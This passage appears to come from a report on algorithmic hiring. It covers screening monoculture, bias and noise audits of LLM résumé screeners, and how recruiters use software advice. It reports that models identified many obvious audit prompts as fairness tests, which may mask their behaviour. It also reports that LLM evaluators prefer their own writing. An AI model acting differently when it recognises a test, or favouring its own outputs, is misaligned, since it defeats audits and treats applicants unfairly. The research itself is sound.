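An applicant rejected by one biased recruiter can try another employer. That helps less under algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers use the same or similar screening models. If five employers each reject half of their applicants and judge independently, an applicant who tries all five has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of being rejected everywhere. If all five use the same model and cut-off, the chance is 50%.

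Employers can also end up between these extremes without sharing a model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that models with shared components, such as training data, tend to fail the same people. In tests on standard data sets, sharing training data reliably had this effect.

Twelve of Pymetrics' games were the same for every position, and the company reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. Noise from a recruiter's bad mood affects one application, and the next recruiter may be in a better mood. But if an applicant plays the games badly because they are tired, every employer that uses Pymetrics will judge them on that result for most of a year.

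Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used, but few people applied to two companies with the same model. Most repeated rejections therefore came from different models scoring the same game play.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared the share of people who failed everywhere with the share they would expect if each position judged independently. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, that baseline is

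chance of failing everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in these data, the share would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The researchers calculated their own baseline from each position's actual rejection rate. The observed share was higher than that baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

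However, a rate above the baseline does not show that sharing a vendor caused it. Separate screeners who can recognise a weak applicant will also tend to reject the same people. Even the recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's study, who disagreed a great deal, agreed more often than they would have by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this with data from Kline, Rose and Walters' audit of 108 large firms. They treated fictitious applicants with the same name and certain other traits as one person. Of those who applied to four jobs, 28.9% heard from no employer, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent with employers judging independently.

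This comparison is weaker than it seems because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Employers had no consistently weak applicants to agree about, so the results would have looked close to independent even if the employers had identical standards. The Pymetrics applicants were real people who differed in ability. To isolate the effect of a shared vendor, researchers would need to see how several unconnected screeners judged the same real applicants.

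### How many applications it takes

Some people may have failed everywhere because they applied for unsuitable jobs. To check, the researchers asked Pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, which was possible because each model always gives the same score to the same game play. They got results for 939 people and 495 models.

Everyone passed at least 52 models, or about 11%. But few people could apply for every kind of job in every country, so the researchers also built a more realistic set of options for each person. It contained the models that person had actually faced, plus any model faced by someone who shared one of those. These sets averaged 145 models per person, compared with the 1.23 the average person had actually faced.

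When the researchers drew positions at random from these sets, it took 25 applications to bring the share of people who failed everywhere below 0.1%. If the judgements had been independent, it would have taken 10. The difference comes mostly from people who do badly on many models. For example, someone who passes only 11% of the models still has about a 6% chance of failing 25 chosen at random.

Passing only puts an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would usually take more attempts. But 84% of the people in the data applied to just one Pymetrics position, and they could also apply to employers that used other vendors or none. The simulation shows how hard it can be to pass one vendor's models, but not how many people any vendor has kept from finding work.

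### Replies to the critics of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger of exclusion is overstated because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. Suppose two firms have one vacancy each and three people apply to both. If the firms share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had turned down. Sharing a ranking changes who is left without a job, but one person would miss out even if the firms ranked the candidates differently.

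This argument assumes that firms work down a ranking of candidates. Pymetrics' models had a fixed cut-off, so a person below it would fail at every firm using the same model, however many stronger candidates had already found work. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more varied algorithms would let more people past a fixed cut-off, but they see little benefit in that unless it leads to a job. They therefore answer the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but do not dispute that the same people may fail repeatedly.

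They also doubt that monoculture makes a whole racial group more likely to lose out. If every available algorithm put some group at the bottom, but not always the same one, a variety of algorithms would protect people better than a single shared one. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude an entire group, but a mixture might do so by coincidence. The Pymetrics data suggest a less extreme problem. The company's hundreds of models put Black and Asian applicants at a disadvantage far more often than Hispanic or White applicants, so having many models from one vendor gave Black and Asian applicants limited protection.

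Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that firms can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own. Suppose two firms hire one person each, in random order, from three candidates, only one of whom is excellent. Each firm's own screen ranks her first 60% of the time and last otherwise. A shared algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time and last otherwise.

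If the firms screen independently, one of them hires her unless both reject her, so she gets a job 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). She gets a job only 80% of the time if they share the algorithm, because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake. Yet neither firm would want to go back to its own screen alone, because it would then hire her only 36% of the time, down from 40% when both share the algorithm.

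Hedden and Raghavan reply that real screeners are not independent either, since recruiters share many prejudices and algorithms often learn from similar data. Firms also have a reason to look for good candidates whom a shared algorithm misses. A shared algorithm could also combine the separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of their separate estimates made the best hires, followed by firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that relied on a single shared estimate did worst. As with recruiters' ratings, though, averaging would not remove a bias that all the estimates shared.

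Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to employers sharing a model, since a mistake about a type of applicant could go uncorrected at every employer. Competition for staff forces some exploration, because firms that miss their first choice must hire someone lower on the list. Over 200 simulated rounds, firms that started with separate information still made better hires than firms that shared one firm's worth. Firms that pooled all their information did better still. But Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that pooling may be impractical, since a vendor that had to collect every hiring manager's opinion of every candidate would save employers little work.

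## Language models as résumé screeners

Pymetrics fitted a separate model to each employer's staff. A large language model (LLM) is already trained, so an employer can start screening résumés by writing an instruction. Without being fitted to the employer's staff, the LLM can't learn past discrimination from that source, but it can learn prejudices from other data and has its own kinds of noise.

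### How an LLM judges an applicant

The employer's instruction determines the form of the LLM's answer. The LLM may rate applicants from 0 to 100, say whether to interview them, or rank them against each other. It can also mark each requirement in a rubric as present, absent or unclear, and leave the decision to the employer.

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The developer then adjusts its behavior in post-training, partly by using people's ratings of its answers. Neither stage normally uses the employer's hiring records, so the LLM does not learn the habits of that employer's recruiters. But it can pick up stereotypes from its training text, and post-training may remove them,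 leave them in place or overcorrect.

LLMs can score résumés without hiring records, but their scores are harder to interpret. When a supervised model predicts a 30% chance of success, the employer can check whether about 30% of such applicants succeed. An LLM's score of 60 out of 100 does not predict any particular outcome, and its meaning depends on the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four LLMs to score résumés and also to accept or reject them. The score that best separated acceptances from rejections was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. A score of 60 therefore usually meant acceptance by two of the models and rejection by the others.

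### Audits by race and sex

An early audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested language models that compare texts instead of answering questions. Such a model turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranks the résumés by how closely their numbers match the job's. The models favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men fared worst, according to the summary in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

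An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had five LLMs score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned experience, education and skills at random and chose names to signal race and sex. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to the researchers' own account, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). It gives these figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

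| Applicant's name suggests | Score compared with a White man's |
|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.38 |
| White woman | +0.22 |
| Black man | −0.30 |

This pattern would barely have shown up in an audit of race alone. With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants would average 0.04 on this scale and White applicants 0.11, a gap of less than a tenth of a point.

Such small differences matter only to applicants near a cut-off. The researchers estimated that about 35% of applicants would pass a cut-off of 80, and that Black women's chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. If 35% of White men passed, 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women would pass, giving an impact ratio of about 0.92 for Black men compared with Black women.

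Gao and colleagues asked models for a yes or no instead of a score. For each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, they created four pairs of profiles, identical apart from a distinctively Black or White name. They tested 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, on 24,024 pairs each. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White names. Gao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 1.6 points among human employers, though Kline, Rose and Walters' main estimate was 2.1. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of those nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

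The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the preference for White names and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since a 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 points and a March 2026 model showed no significant gap. However, the researchers did not test the effect of post-training, and their contrast between old and new models depends on a single old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's results also conflicted, since it gave women higher scores in one audit but answered yes for men more often in the other.

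Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question explains such contradictions. They sent five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The requests presented the same cases under different names and asked the models to rate them, accept or reject them, or rank them. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and changing the form of the question did not detectably reverse the direction of any gap.

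Shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much above 0.5 points. Black applicants' ratings averaged 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. These estimates are precise for the résumés tested, but the researchers used only 12.

On this evidence, recent LLMs discriminate by name less than GPT-3.5-turbo did, and probably less than the average large employer in Kline and colleagues' audit. But the audits of LLMs, like those of human employers, detect only unequal treatment, not the other two kinds of bias.

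### Why the audits disagree

An audit that asks an LLM yes-or-no questions can detect a preference only if it is strong enough to change the answer. Roy and colleagues gave an LLM called MiniMax-M3 a résumé for a backend software engineer, then removed the evidence for three required qualifications. The résumé's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. A name that lowered the score by two or three points would probably not have changed the decision either, so a yes-or-no audit of this case could have missed the bias.

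The direction of gender bias can also depend on whether a model is asked about hiring or pay. In Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo's *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were 14% more likely on average to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet most of the models offered women lower pay. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce bias, but it made them 15 to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

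Audits also differ in how they signal group membership. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's sex or race outright and tested six small models that anyone can download. These models recommended jobs less strongly to women when the advertisement used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and less strongly to non-White candidates when it used phrases like "seamless cultural fit". The explicit labels caused most of the effect, so these results may not apply to résumés that reveal race only through a name. In the main comparison for women, the job titles changed along with the wording, from jobs like regional director to jobs like patient care coordinator, so the kind of job may have contributed to the difference.

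Most audits also give the model much less information than an employer would. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave the models a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested models from several developers, including Anthropic, where Marks works. The models showed almost no bias when given simple prompts with anti-bias instructions. When the prompts kept those instructions but added the realistic details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results do not rule out such gaps in newer models.

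Removing names did not eliminate racial bias. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. This alone produced a racial gap in the models' decisions. The models' written justifications used neutral terms and did not reveal the bias.

Changing the model internally worked better than giving it instructions. An LLM represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for text about Black and White people, and for text about women and men, to find the direction in which each pair differed. As the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. Employers need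 access to the model's activations to do this, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not normally provide.

An LLM may also respond differently if the prompt is obviously a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names suggesting different races, the models always ranked them equal. They also ranked the copies equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings across races are not clear evidence of a hidden preference. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described both kinds of request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of recognising a test from that of seeing identical applications.

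The researchers' main ranking results come from disguised tests, in which the applications also differed in quality. The models described only 2% of these as bias tests when answering in their own words. When they had to pick a purpose from a list, they chose a fairness test for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of sets with no demographic contrast, so seeing the option listed apparently led them to choose it.

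### Arbitrary differences behind a small average gap

A model can make many arbitrary decisions and still show a small average gap. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The published gap implies that about 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so most of them cancelled out, leaving an average gap of only three percentage points. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in 2% of pairs.

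Roy and colleagues found something similar with Indian surnames. They detected no overall difference in scores between surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes and those that were not. Yet GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and in other cases the protected group's surname scored higher. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the scores, so the examples don't show how common such differences are. This is a form of pattern noise, which can keep someone from getting an interview without creating a diversity gap.

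### Repeated scores for the same résumé

LLMs also vary from one run to the next because they usually choose each token at random, according to its probability. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, two runs on the same résumé will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A setting called temperature controls this randomness. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, then

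probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. In the example, reducing T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most probable token.

Some models score identical résumés more consistently than others. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) measured this variation using the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their average. The figure was close to 0% for some models but reached 29.5% for a version of Gemini judging an underqualified applicant. At an average score of 40, that would be a standard deviation of about 12 points.

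*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) found less variation. Nine LLMs each scored the same applications four times on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average standard deviation was at most half a point for every model. Variation this small can still change who gets an interview. Suppose two applicants would average 7.0 and 7.5 over many runs, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a single run, the lower-rated applicant scores higher about 24% of the time. Averaging four runs for each applicant reduces this to about 8%.

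In early 2026, staff at the campaign group Privacy International created ten identical listings for each of two jobs on the commercial recruitment platforms Manatal and Talenteria, then applied to every listing with the same CV. According to the group's *Humanless Resources?*, both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the scores varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

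The test used only two people's CVs, and its consequences depended on cut-offs the group chose. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that staff set Talenteria to reject applicants who scored below 6 out of 10 and send those who scored from 6 to 9 to interview. A different cut-off would affect different applicants. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that its scores could vary somewhat, but pointed out that qualified recruiters may also weigh the same CV differently. It has since replaced its GPT-4-generation models with newer ones.

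### Order, wording and model version

Some variation comes from the order in which software presents the applications. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four applicants, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in those rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference. When they asked four other LLMs to choose between two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. When the stronger one came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra were more likely to choose the weaker résumé than the stronger one. Because the preferred position differs between models, an employer can't correct for order with one standard adjustment. It can submit each pair in both orders and treat contradictory answers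 as a tie, or shuffle a longer list several times and average the results. If it does neither and the software lists applicants alphabetically, the noise becomes a consistent advantage for some surnames.

Rewriting a résumé without changing its evidence of competence can also reverse a model's choice between applicants, according to *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026). Two keyword-matching methods reversed only 4 to 5% of their choices, much less often than the LLMs. But the rewrites kept many of the key phrases, which helped keyword matching, and the paper tested only small LLMs. The wording of the employer's instruction may matter less for bias. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring tests, two alternative versions of the instruction did not detectably change the gap between Black and White applicants.

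Changing the model can have a larger effect. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés. GPT-5.1 was the most lenient. Talenteria releases a new version of its product about once a month and lets some customers choose which OpenAI model to use. Two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart could therefore be held to different standards, as they could be with two different recruiters. Employers can avoid this by keeping the same model until they fill the job, or by rescoring every applicant after a change.

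Models can differ in severity and still put applicants in a similar order. The rankings by the nine LLMs in Pagan and colleagues' study had an average correlation of at least 0.91, while the four recruiters in Avery and colleagues' noise audit had a correlation of 0.66. This comparison favors the LLMs, because Pagan and colleagues mixed close matches for each job with weaker ones, which made the candidates easier to rank. Such close agreement also means that algorithmic monoculture can be a problem even when employers use different LLMs.

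### Why temperature zero does not make a score accurate

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation between runs, but not always all of it. Two of the services Vohra and Ravikiran used still added randomness that the researchers could not control. Roy and colleagues ran each test 20 times at temperature zero to allow for differences between runs.

Even if setting the temperature to zero made a model's answers perfectly repeatable, it would not make them more accurate. The model would always give the more probable answer, so two almost identical applicants, one with a 51% probability of "yes" and the other with 49%, can get opposite results that look completely certain. Names, order and wording would still affect the results because they change the probabilities themselves.

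MiniMax-M3's results for the backend engineer were repeatable but not accurate. It shortlisted the résumé in all 20 runs even after Roy and colleagues had removed evidence for three requirements, so it would have scored perfectly in a noise audit. When the researchers had models check each requirement separately, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

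Accuracy also depends on how similar the applicants are. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified applicant in 96% of pairs with different relevant qualifications, but models did worse when the two résumés were more alike. An employer with many good applicants mostly has to choose between similar résumés. Both studies measured whether a model recognises qualifications on paper. They did not follow applicants into jobs, so they cannot show whether the people a model chose would do the job well.

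### A preference for AI-written applications

Applicants use LLMs too, and some screening models favour LLM-written text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before LLMs were widely used and had several LLMs rewrite the summary at the top of each résumé. They then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original.

The researchers measured self-preference as the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the human's. After adjusting for writing quality, they found a self-preference of 67 to 82% in most of the models tested, so these models would choose their own version over an equally good human one about 84 to 91% of the time. Pagan and colleagues understate the result by describing the 67 to 82% as the share of choices for the model's own text.

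Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. The impact ratio for people who wrote their own would be between 0.81 and 0.63. Their disadvantage was greatest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary screening, because the models were given only the summaries. Pagan and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model the rest of the application too. They had 11 LLMs write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those LLMs score the letters. When the evaluators had only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points out of 10 on average. When they also had the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12 points. All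 the letters came from LLMs, however, so the experiment does not show how a candidate's own letter would have scored.

Privacy International also found that both platforms scored ChatGPT's CVs above those its staff had written, even though ChatGPT had left out the names of employers and universities. Talenteria replied that its software does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs. It said that a CV tailored to the job description contains more matching terms and may therefore look more suitable.

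Pagan and colleagues' results support that explanation. Evaluators rewarded a letter's similarity to the job advertisement most, followed by its readability. Once the researchers accounted for such features, the choice of LLM explained almost nothing more. If the same is true of CVs, a person could gain much of the advantage by closely following the advertisement's wording. But the screening model would then be partly rewarding skill at tailoring an application, which matters little in many jobs.

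Xu and colleagues reduced models' preference for their own text over human writing by 17 to 63%, which still left a substantial preference in many cases. They did this by telling the evaluator to ignore who or what had written the text, and by combining its vote with those of smaller models that were less likely to recognise their own writing.

### Who might lose

People who write their own applications have the most to lose, but applicants who use a weaker LLM may also suffer. In Pagan and colleagues' study, letters from two small models that run on a personal computer did worst. The researchers estimated the effect on shortlists of 25 from 50 candidates. When everyone used the same writing model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates used one of the small models and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8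 more lost theirs. With some evaluators, the additional loss reached 3.2.

Pagan and colleagues attribute the displacement of about two candidates, who would have been displaced anyway, to scoring noise. Some of those displacements may have been deserved, though, because adding a letter gave the evaluators new information about the candidates.

The researchers expect poorer applicants to lose most, reasoning that people who cannot pay for a leading model must use a small one. This may overstate the problem, since several leading companies offer free versions of their chatbots. The study did not measure who uses which tool, and it gave every candidate the same gender-neutral name, so it cannot show whether the preference would widen a diversity gap. If members of an underrepresented group were less likely to use a favoured LLM, a screen that treated every name equally could still select fewer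 of them.

AI-written applications may also hurt capable applicants. A good cover letter used to be some evidence of ability and effort, but anyone can now produce one in seconds. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Galdin and Silbert on Freelancer.com, which found that AI writing made applications less informative and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result.

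## From a machine's score to a more diverse workforce

A screening tool produces a score or a shortlist, and people usually make the decisions that follow. Houser's last premise is that better selection will raise the hiring, promotion and retention of underrepresented groups. Whether it does depends on how recruiters use the software's advice, whom managers hire from the shortlist, and who stays.

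### Following biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how closely people follow a biased screening tool. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and obtained usable data from 528. Participants did not have to be professional recruiters. They had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview for a job. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

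Without recommendations, 49% of participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs such as construction manager. That share rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When a less extreme version favoured White candidates 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. The recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor.

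The experiment made it easy to follow the AI because its recommendations never required choosing a weaker candidate, and participants earned the same whomever they picked. The results therefore show that people may not correct a tool's bias when candidates are similar, but they do not show that people would follow the tool if it recommended someone plainly worse.

Professionals with money at stake followed AI much less closely. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some decided without AI, some saw grades from a model that ignored sex and nationality, and others saw grades from a model that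 used both and favoured men and Germans. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

This weak influence still reversed a bias. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the neutral model favoured neither sex, and those with the biased model favoured men. Participants with AI knew whether their model was neutral or biased, but followed both kinds equally. Their own preferences affected their choices as much as they did for participants without AI. The European Commission ran the study, and its EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

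### Accurate advice and inattentive recruiters

A recruiter can catch the software's mistakes by checking its advice, but checking takes effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how better software can lead to worse decisions. Suppose checking an application always reveals the right decision, but is worth the effort only if the software's advice has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the software is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks and gets every decision right. If it is right 85% of the time, checking is no longer worth the effort, so the recruiter accepts its advice and gets 15% of decisions wrong.

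To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only mathematical ability, which he could compare with each applicant's test results. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no software or software that was 100%, 85% or 75% accurate, and told them how accurate it was. The two imperfect programs came from engineers in the *Biased Programmers?* experiment.

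On average, recruiters with software were more accurate than those without it. But recruiters with the 75% program were more accurate than those with the 85% program. That difference was statistically significant only on a scale that took account of recruiters' confidence. On simple yes-or-no decisions, it could have been due to chance. Recruiters with the 75% program also spent longer on each application and accepted the program's advice less often. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the 75% program's benefit.

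The experiment measured accuracy rather than diversity, but it suggests that an employer can't rely on recruiters to catch a good model's remaining errors. If those errors fell mainly on one group, recruiters who had stopped checking would miss them.

### Overruling the software

Recruiters who overrule software make better choices than it does only if they have relevant information that it lacks. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire anyone they liked. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed in the job just over 25% longer.

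The researchers then measured how often managers overruled the test. They counted each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated person and not the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and a manager hires four greens and one yellow. Six greens were passed over for the yellow applicant, which makes six pairs. Hiring all five yellows would have made 50, so the exception rate is 6 / 50, or 12%. The average rate across the firms' applicant pools was 22%.

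Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that these managers were trading shorter stays for more productive workers. This suggests that managers often overruled the test because of favouritism or misjudgement. However, the data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after the green applicants had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The study also does not show whether the exceptions helped or hurt any demographic group.

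Bursell and Roumbanis studied diversity in hiring at one of Sweden's largest food retailers. They compared the company's traditional process with one in which an algorithm scored applicants' questionnaires and tests, then gave recruiters a list of qualified candidates. In Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, the sociologist Moa Bursell said that people with non-European-sounding names made up a proportionate share of the list and that their test results were no worse than other applicants', but recruiters rejected a disproportionate number of them. She said recruiters invited women in proportion to their share of the list.

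Bursell also found that hiring was more diverse under the traditional process, where recruiters controlled every stage, despite their bias against these names. Adopting the algorithm had therefore made hiring less diverse, even though it selected groups proportionately. The study did not establish why. Bursell suggests that recruiters may have their own ways of creating diversity when they run the whole process. That would fit the French trial, in which anonymous résumés stopped employers from favouring minority candidates. Her account gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and most of the jobs were at checkouts and in warehouses.

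Human review had the opposite effect at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, and they can ignore these recommendations. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted.

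| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top picks, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |

The last two rows cover different jobs, because recruiters decided when to look at the recommendations, often based on a job's industry and difficulty. The small advantage of combining recruiters and software may therefore reflect the kinds of job involved. It is more reliable to compare candidates for the same jobs. Where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 for the software's top picks and 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted. Recruiters narrowed the gap by choosing selectively from the list, which raised the ratio to 0.79, and by finding other candidates themselves, for whom it was 0.88. Kaya and Bogers had no data on who was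 eventually hired, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

Reviewing the software's list thus reduced ethnic diversity at the Swedish company and increased gender diversity at the Danish one. To know the effect at its own firm, an employer would have to compare three groups: the people the software recommends, the people recruiters choose from its list, and the people recruiters would have chosen without the list.

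### Why a balanced shortlist may not produce balanced hiring

Some employers require equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) showed in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* that this may not lead to equal numbers of hires, even if the hiring manager is unbiased and the men and women who apply are equally good.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the software shortlists the best 20 of each. That is the top 10% of the men but the top 20% of the women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. A manager then hires 12 people from the shortlist. If the manager ranks candidates exactly as the software does, the 12 will be the top 4% of all applicants, or eight men and four women. Women then make up a third of hires, the same as their share of applicants, so balancing the shortlist makes no difference. If the manager's judgement is unrelated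 to the software's, the manager will rate the two groups equally and hire six of each on average.

Real managers fall between these extremes. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among all applicants, then for each shortlisted group

average manager's score = θ × average software score

where θ is the correlation between the two. In the example, the shortlisted men average 1.76 on the software's scale and the women 1.40, a gap of 0.36. With a θ of 0.43, the gap on the manager's scale is 0.15. The shortlisted women are therefore somewhat less likely to be hired, although the manager treats everyone alike. An observer who saw women's share fall after the interview could mistake this for bias.

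Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the average of 0.43 from about 800,000 applications to eight US technology companies. They used this average and the estimates for individual jobs to simulate the effect of balanced shortlists in jobs where women were a minority of applicants.

| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on shortlist | Women among those passing the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
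| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Product and design | 33% | 50% | 43% |
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| All jobs studied | 31% | 50% | 41% |

The researchers expect balanced shortlists to work less well in technical jobs, because résumés show technical skills clearly enough for screeners and managers to agree. But the correlation in engineering was 0.45, barely above average, so women's low share of applicants probably explains most of engineering's lower final figure. Engineering also had the largest gain, 13 percentage points.

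These figures may understate the effect of a balanced shortlist. The researchers inferred both sets of scores from résumés and job descriptions, but a real manager also learns things in the interview, which would make the manager's judgement less like the software's. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that managers don't become more sceptical of women once they know about the policy.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose software that complements the manager instead of imitating them. It uses one model to score applicants and another to predict the manager's scores. It then shortlists equal numbers of men and women who score high on the first model, while keeping the two groups' average predicted manager scores as close as possible. Of the seven methods tested in simulations, this one produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. Software that is less similar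 to the manager can also improve quality, because when the two use different information, each catches more of the other's mistakes. Training the software on managers' past decisions makes it more similar to them, which raises θ and weakens the effect of a balanced shortlist.

Any shortlist with equal numbers of men and women requires different cut-offs for each when the applicant pools are unequal. If women were 31% of applicants, their selection rate would be about 2.2 times men's, and men's impact ratio would be about 0.45. Requiring the shortlist to match the mix of applicants would avoid this gap, but in the simulations it slightly reduced women's share of hires, because the companies' screeners had already been passing women at a higher rate than men.

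### How quickly hiring changes a workforce

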